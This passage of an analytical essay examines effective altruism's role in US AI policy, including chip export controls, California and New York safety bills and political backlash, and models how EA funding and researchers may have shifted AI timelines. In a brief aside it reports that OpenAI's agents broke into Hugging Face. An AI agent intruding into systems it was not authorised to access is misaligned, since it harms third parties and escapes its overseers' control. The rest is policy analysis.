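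In October 2023 Matheny told a RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week. Biden's executive order on AI, signed at the end of that month, required developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to the government. Senator Ted Cruz concluded in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that RAND had played an "outsized role" in drafting the order.

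RAND answered that its job is to do research and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). A spokesperson later told Fox News Digital that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order. That could be true even if his colleagues helped the White House a great deal. Either way, the order let companies train models as fast as before while they filed their reports, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

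The documents that the Washington Examiner published in April 2026 concern Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar at CSET. Matheny hired him under the personnel act to work on AI policy at the White House. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, but the government reimbursed the university every month. This weakens the suggestion that a donor was paying a White House official, though Open Philanthropy had helped fund the work that made him a candidate.

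Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner cautions that ties to CSET don't show that the centre or its donors dictated his views. Buchanan also said he had spent his career trying to ensure that "the United States — not China — leads the world in AI". Many American officials share that aim, but Open Philanthropy had founded CSET partly to make them less preoccupied with it.

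### The limits on chip exports to China

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling the most powerful AI chips to China, and said it would usually refuse them. It also restricted sales of the machines Chinese companies would need to make such chips themselves. Whether a chip needed a licence depended on how fast it could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the department rewrote the rule to stop most of these sales.

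Several people with EA-funded careers worked on this policy. Semafor described Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of Biden's chip restrictions. The Examiner found two Horizon fellows whose published profiles mention export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. CSET had published detailed studies of the chips and machines that China couldn't make.

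But people with no link to effective altruism had wanted such limits for years. The first Trump administration had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American chip technology and pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In 2021 a commission on AI and national security, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter controls. Matheny was a member, but so were executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Three weeks before the 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that America must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Officials justified the rule by citing Chinese weapons and surveillance, not the danger of losing control of AI.

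The United States would therefore probably have imposed some limits without CSET. CSET's researchers may have led the government to impose them sooner, or to aim them more precisely at the chips that train large models.

Critics say the limits made the rivalry worse by signaling to China's leaders that America meant to hold their country back in AI, whatever China did about safety. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in 2024 set up a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its chip industry. The limits were not the only cause, since China had been trying to make more of its own chips since well before 2022, and its government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

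Supporters say the limits slowed a competitor. Their best evidence comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yet DeepSeek trained V3, the base for its R1 model, on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to get around the first version of the rule. The best Chinese models are now some months behind the best American ones, but that gap alone doesn't show how well the limits worked, because nobody knows how large it would be without them.

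Slowing China doesn't by itself delay the arrival of a new capability in the world. Suppose an American company would reach it in January 2028 and a Chinese one in July. If chip controls delay the Chinese company by a year, the world still gets the capability in January. The American company's lead grows from six months to 18, and it could use that time for safety work.

The limits could even speed up the American company by leaving it more chips. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips and would have sold 20 of them in China. If American buyers got those 20 as well, their supply would rise by a quarter, from 80 to 100. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, that increase would lower a model's loss by about 1%. The gain would be even smaller if Sam Altman is right that American companies weren't short of the best chips.

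Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, tried to strengthen this effect in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Congress left the bill out of that year's final defence act.

The larger danger is political. American officials who see AI as a contest with China can cite that contest to argue against any rule that might slow American companies. They could do this before 2022, but chip controls designed to preserve America's lead make the argument sound more natural. Safety advocates who supported the controls to buy time may therefore have made it harder to pass safety rules in that time.

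The 2022 limits on China are often confused with a later rule, as in the Examiner's account of Buchanan. In January 2025, during its last week, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have sorted countries into three groups and capped the number of advanced chips that most of them could buy. Anthropic urged Trump's officials to keep export controls in place. In May, the officials withdrew the diffusion rule just before companies had to comply with it, but the 2022 limits remained. Trump loosened those separately that December, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government got a quarter of the revenue.

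### Protecting the big companies

Another charge is that effective altruists can end up helping OpenAI or Anthropic even if they are sincere. Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an old story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned to ban alcohol and bootleggers got rich from the ban. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists are people who honestly fear the technology, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that new competitors can't afford to follow.

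Cruz opened an investigation. In a July 2024 letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he told the commerce secretary that Biden's order would hold back innovation and "protect powerful and established AI companies". He suspected that agencies had met the order's deadlines with staff on loan from outside groups, and named Dustin Moskovitz as one of the people paying those staff. He sent similar requests to three other agencies, according to *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024). He also asked the Justice Department to examine whether foreign groups, including GovAI, should have registered as foreign agents, according to the committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*.

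Cruz was right that the public should know who pays for government staff, but his conclusion that large AI companies were steering policy from inside government is weaker. He treated Moskovitz's interests as the industry's because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but Google and Meta had no reason to want what he wanted. The complaint about foreign influence is odder, since much of GovAI's money came from Open Philanthropy in California.

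Open Philanthropy's spokesman had already answered the general charge in Politico, arguing that rules for frontier models would fall on companies with vast resources and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Critics replied that any limit on who may do risky work would favour the companies already doing it. How much a rule favours those companies depends largely on its design. A licence keeps newcomers out until a regulator approves them, while a duty that applies only above a very high level of spending doesn't affect most newcomers until they have the money to reach that level.

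### The state laws

EA-funded groups made their clearest attempts to restrain AI companies through state bills in California and New York. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the first, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe.

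The lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which in California means helping to shape it and campaigning for it. Encode, a student-founded group, and Economic Security Action California, which works on economic policy, also co-sponsored it. Wang (2026) points out in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that Encode's published list of supporters includes Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

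| Bill | Main requirements | Part played by EA-linked groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Safety plan, means of shutdown, outside audits, liability for catastrophes | The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode co-sponsored it | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety policy, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers | Encode and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored it | Signed, September 2025 |
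| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety policy, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Encode worked on it | Signed, December 2025 |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. After lawmakers amended it, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill would have bound the big companies, and most of them fought it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such bills protect them. Andreessen's firm, which also fought the bill, had a better objection. Many start-ups build on models that Meta gives away, and Meta might have stopped releasing them if it could be sued for what others did with them.

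Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. He then asked three experts for advice, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later served as a trustee of Anthropic. Wiener used their report to write SB 53, which dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the liability. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, is directly tied to effective altruism through its co-founder Nick Beckstead, who had run the FTX Future Fund.

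New York's RAISE Act also lost its strongest provision. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only after lawmakers promised to bring it closer to California's law.

SB 1047 could have delayed some launches, for example if an auditor had found that a company wasn't following its plan. The two laws that passed will delay very little, since they mostly require large developers to publish and follow policies like those the leading companies already had. But they do make it harder for a company to quietly drop its promises. Effective altruists deserve some of the credit for that, along with Wiener, the New York bill's author Alex Bores and the other groups that campaigned.

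The industry took even these modest laws seriously. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the first donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million and chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Anthropic is the main donor to Public First, a rival group that takes the opposing side.

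### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, attacked the movement's donors in November 2025. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Eva Roytburg (2025) in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced the funding of hundreds of groups to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. He also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

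The donations are real, though much of the money pays for technical research rather than persuasion. The poll is weak evidence that the donations changed anyone's mind, because China and America differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a technology the government favours. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in defence of effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If propaganda about extinction had caused the distrust, one would expect them to fear extinction instead. Open Philanthropy said it supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks and wanted people to enjoy the technology's benefits.

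Adelstein's argument has since become harder to make. In a September 2026 Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But by then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, so people may have been reacting to the news rather than to anyone's donations.

That month the administration attacked effective altruism as part of its own campaign for AI. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United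 States military into submission". Trump called the idea that AI might take over "a hoax".

A memo then circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The adviser named Dario Amodei as one of the people who had built the network, and accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The mention of shrimp refers to a debate in the movement about whether they can suffer.

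The administration's main argument for all this was that the safety worldview would make America fall behind China. Officials were using this race argument against people whose colleagues had helped write the chip limits. Forlini describes another motive, to discredit worries about AI before they lead to laws. An official could have both motives, since someone who sincerely fears losing to China has reason to want those worries discredited.

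Wang makes a more specific accusation in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, that effective altruists planned a campaign for a slowdown and used the Hugging Face accident and *Pacing the Frontier* to promote it. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, did help organise the employees' statement. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy. These ties are good evidence that people from the movement helped the signers, but they don't show that anybody planned the crisis, since the accident happened at OpenAI and campaigners on any subject try to move quickly when events help their cause.

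Leaders of the movement mostly responded by trying to explain themselves. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former trustee of Anthropic's trust, said, "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes." He added that global health had received much more of the movement's money than AI for many years (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). This is true of the movement as a whole, but it doesn't address criticism of what the AI money paid for. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought the attention was a sign that the movement was now large enough to influence the world.

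The route into government that Politico described is still open despite the campaign. Horizon took applications for its 2027 fellows until 30 August 2026, with pay that could reach $190,000 a year or more. Its notice to students at Rutgers University lists the White House and the Department of War (the Pentagon) among the places its fellows have worked.

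## How large the effect could be, compared with money, chips and rival states

In 2025 EA donors gave roughly one dollar to AI safety for every thousand that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta spent on data centres, chips and other equipment. EA-aligned investors once supplied most of Anthropic's money, but their share of the industry's funding is now negligible. If money alone decided when AGI arrives, effective altruism could hardly have changed the date. But a few good researchers can matter a great deal, and so can a small sum given to a company with little other funding.

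### The sums

Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave perhaps $30 million. The four technology companies' capital spending that year was roughly $400 billion. For 2026, the highest projection of Coefficient Giving's safety grants is $1 billion, while the research institute Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI will be close to $1 trillion.

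| Period | EA-aligned money | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Up to $704 million invested in Anthropic | Anthropic's computing costs in 2023, $433 million | about 160% |
| 2025 | About $430 million in AI safety grants | Capital spending by four technology companies, about $400 billion | about 0.1% |
| 2026 | Perhaps $1 billion in AI safety grants | Capital spending on AI, close to $1 trillion | about 0.1% |

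The lower two rows exaggerate the gap a little, because Amazon's total includes warehouses and much of the equipment isn't used for frontier models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Even if only a third of the money went to frontier AI, the safety grants would equal about 0.3% of that third.

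The top row shows how much timing matters. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 million a day. The $704 million from its first two funding rounds would last less than a week at that rate, compared with more than a year and a half at the 2023 rate.

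The early investors mattered only if nobody else would have taken their place. Tallinn has written that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the same amount elsewhere in the first round, perhaps on better terms, but didn't want ordinary venture capitalists pushing for profit. He thought it plausible that investors who shared the founders' aims helped with early recruiting. His account is favourable and he has a stake in the answer. It also covers only the $124 million round, not the much larger one that Bankman-Fried led.

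### Why a few researchers can outweigh billions

A company can improve a model by using more chips or by using them better. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the scaling laws before he co-founded Anthropic, now stresses using them better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company set limits on its models' pretraining loss and cross a limit only when it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

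Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms for this, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He also shows that models can improve a lot while their loss stays the same. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but better reinforcement learning after pretraining raised their scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149.

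Anthropic has an obvious reason to say skill matters more than size. But Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wants regulators to lower their training-compute threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. He also says computing power is still an important foundation for research, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports.

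Outside estimates agree that algorithms improve quickly, but not on how quickly:

- Epoch AI says that the computing power needed for a given ability falls several times over each year, possibly tenfold or more, and that the estimates are "incredibly uncertain".
- Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that it had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They looked mainly at pretraining.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute that Yudkowsky founded, gets 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025. It includes later stages of training, and measures how cheaply developers could match an ability that somebody had already reached.
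- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed twelvefold and better model designs 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these come to a little under twofold a year.

These rates give a rough estimate of how much time one good idea saves. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective computing grows 15-fold. An idea that doubles efficiency then saves log 2 / log 15 of a year, or about three months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the same idea saves only about two months, because the field would have made up the difference sooner without it.

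A donor could not easily buy the same gain, since doubling efficiency saves $1 billion on a training run that would have cost $2 billion. But the idea speeds up worldwide progress by the full three months only if nobody else would have had it in that time. If a researcher at Google would have found it four weeks later, it speeds up progress by four weeks at most.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

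rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the number of researchers without buying more chips speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling the chips alone speeds it up by 37%. If ten of the 40 people at Anthropic in April 2022 had come because of effective altruism, and the company couldn't have replaced them, its research would have gone about 15% more slowly without them. Losing ten people from a staff of 5,000 would slow research by about 0.1%. The number ten is invented, and the formula treats all researchers as equally good, which they aren't. But the example still shows why a recruit in 2022 could matter much more than one in 2026.

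### A simple model of arrival dates

Slowing one company down isn't the same as slowing down the world. The following model uses invented dates to show what else one needs to know:

1. The leading company reaches some capability in month 0, and its closest rival reaches it in month 3. The gap, G, is three months.
2. Now remove the leader. If the rival carries on exactly as before, the world gets the capability in month 3, so the delay is three months.
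3. The rival probably wouldn't carry on as before. Call the change in its date C. C is positive if the rival had been hurrying to keep up, or had been learning from the leader's work. It is negative if the rival picks up the leader's staff, chips and investors.
4. The total delay is D = G + C.

| Gap (G) | Change in the rival's date (C) | Delay to the world (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | 3 months |
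| 1 month | none | 1 month |
| 6 months | none | 6 months |
| 3 months | 6 months later | 9 months |
| 3 months | 2 months sooner | 1 month |
| 3 months | 5 months sooner | 2 months sooner than with the leader |

In the last row, removing the leader speeds up AI. That could happen if two companies with 100 researchers each were duplicating each other's work, and one company with all 200 researchers and all the chips would have made faster progress.

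The answer depends on C, which could be much larger than G and is much harder to know. The American companies are usually only a few months apart, and in the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. So G for a single American company is probably between zero and four months. Nobody can observe C. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's racing makes others race to superintelligence too, so he would presumably estimate that C is positive. Someone who thinks OpenAI would have hired back most of Anthropic's founders would give a smaller or even negative estimate.

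If Anthropic is behind when a capability arrives, the sum doesn't include G, and removing Anthropic changes only how fast the leader was going. The best documented example of such an effect is the rumour that hurried ChatGPT's launch, but OpenAI had already trained the model, so C was zero for the capability itself.

The model also becomes less useful the further back it is applied. If DeepMind had never existed, OpenAI might not have started when it did, and without OpenAI there would have been no Anthropic. The "closest rival" in 2026 would then be a company with a different history, and today's three-month gaps can't be used to estimate when it would have arrived. People who think the movement's influence amounts to years usually have this kind of chain of events in mind.

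Effective altruism is also only part of the reason these companies exist. If, without the movement, Anthropic would have raised its early money elsewhere and hired the same people, then the movement caused none of D.

### What the AI Futures Project found about a six-week delay

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimate that Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model from November to January postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They think the true figure is slightly higher.

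The forecasters model AI progress as a loop in which researchers and AI systems run experiments on chips, find better training methods, and use them to make AI that can do more of the research. They compare milestone dates with and without a given delay, and report the median from a wide range of possible results.

The delay has little effect because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep working with the models they already have, and can use what they learn in the postponed training run. The final date moves back by about 6% of the 42 days, or roughly two and a half days. The earlier rule of thumb, that a leader's six-week delay sets the world back by up to six weeks, is an upper limit because it assumes that all further progress has to wait for that one training run.

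Delays at a different point in the loop do much more. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The forecasts for these waits assume that companies keep them up as AI takes over more of the research:

| Delay | Effect on full automation of AI research | Effect on automation of nearly all white-collar work |
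|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They estimated that the shorter wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are longer than the waits because each new model starts helping with research later, and the lost help adds up. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't provide that much time.

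Speeding up one training run should have a similarly small effect. If a donor's money let a company today start training a model six weeks early, while its research continued at the same speed, the world might get dangerous capabilities a few days sooner. If so, a careful company can't delay those capabilities much by itself, and the accusation that donors started a disaster is somewhat weaker.

That reassurance doesn't apply to founding a company, because a new laboratory adds years of research and constantly puts pressure on its rivals, whereas delaying a training run barely changes either. The forecasts also concern a future in which AI does most of the research. In 2022 people did nearly all of it, so if a laboratory had not existed, its staff's ideas would have been missing too. Lifland and colleagues want an international slowdown lasting many years, so a low figure for a voluntary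 delay supports their case, but they published their more favourable figures for waiting periods beside it.

### Chips, Google's transformer, profit and China

**Chips.** Nvidia designed its graphics chips for video games, and Hinton's students trained their 2012 network on two of them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year. Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Effective altruists did nothing to create the gaming market, and without cheap chips, the founders inspired by the early warnings would have had little to build with.

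Chips matter for research as well as for training. METR attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the study, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thinks progress is already more than twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, and that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more chips for experiments. Allowing for this, he puts AI's own share below half. If either of them is even broadly right, the next data centre will affect the speed of AI more than the next few people to join a safety team.

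Eight researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, in a paper about translation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the switch to it from an older kind of network as a huge improvement that grows with the size of the model. Every company in this history has depended on it. EA-aligned researchers did a lot to show what it could do when scaled up, but without the transformer they would have had a much worse design to scale.

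In their work on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues advised devoting too much computing power to bigger models and too little to more data, an error DeepMind researchers corrected in 2022. So the scaling work probably sped AI up by persuading OpenAI to spend more, and slowed it a little by making the spending less efficient.

Garrison Lovely's argument that business interests stand in the way of stopping the race fits the years after ChatGPT very well. A company with paying customers and eager shareholders doesn't need effective altruism to keep going. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023, more than 400 times Open Philanthropy's grant. Epoch AI says that rapid growth in revenue and investment lets OpenAI and Anthropic add computing power faster than the world as a whole, though this can't continue once they use most of the world's computing power.

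**China.** If every American company stopped, Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have less to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, and could also steal algorithms and the models themselves. The 6–12-month gap suggests a delay of about a year at most if Chinese developers kept up their current pace. Since they would slow down, C is positive in the simple model, and the real delay could be well over a year.

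Chinese companies also have far less computing power in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's government would have wanted leading AI companies whether or not effective altruism existed, but how fast they advance depends partly on what happens in San Francisco.

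### Published estimates, and why they differ

A few people have tried to estimate how much safety-minded researchers have sped up or delayed artificial general intelligence. Most did so in online discussions, and none had a way to check their estimates.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Change in the date of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks sooner |
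| Oliver Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks sooner |
| A defender of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | All the people with EA or longtermist motives who worked at OpenAI | 6 months to 3 years sooner |
| Lifland and colleagues | Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days later |
| Gould and Bostock | A 14-day wait after each new model | 37 days later |

The third estimate is by far the largest, and it came from someone who thought the grant had probably done good. This person admitted to believing in a bigger speed-up than most people they talked to. They considered the $30 million almost irrelevant compared with the work of the staff, most of whom, they said, would have been at OpenAI even without the grant.

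Greenblatt's formula shows what the estimate requires. Suppose safety-minded people did a fifth of OpenAI's research from 2017 to 2023, and OpenAI couldn't have replaced any of them. Without them, research would have gone at 0.8^0.55, or 88%, of its actual speed. Six years of progress would have taken nearly 6.8 years, a delay of about nine months. If they did a twentieth of the research, the delay would have been two months. For a delay of three years, they would need to have done more than half of it.

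Six months is therefore plausible for OpenAI if a fairly large share of its research staff came for these reasons. Three years looks too high on the formula, but that leaves out the particular influence of a few people. Amodei's decision to make language models larger, for example, may have mattered more than the work of fifty ordinary researchers. But OpenAI would have replaced most of the people it lost, and if it had fallen far enough behind, Google would have reached the same capabilities first.

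Much of the disagreement arises because people imagine removing different things. Christiano and Habryka imagined removing a product, and asked how much investment it had brought in. The grant's defender imagined removing a group of people and everything they did over several years. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a discussion among people worried about AI, separates the company's founding from its present work. One contributor thinks that Amodei's early work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably brought advanced AI significantly closer, but that Anthropic's presence now has a smaller effect, "at least a little", because other companies are also at the frontier. The same contributor expects competition to make even companies that don't worry about extinction less careful before a launch, since a rival's product makes it more tempting to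 release one with bugs.

The estimates also can't be added together. OpenAI's safety-minded staff helped to make ChatGPT, so the third row includes some of the effect counted in the first two. The two delays at the bottom are forecasts about models that don't exist yet, and the longer one assumes that companies will keep waiting 14 days each time, even as each day of waiting costs them more.
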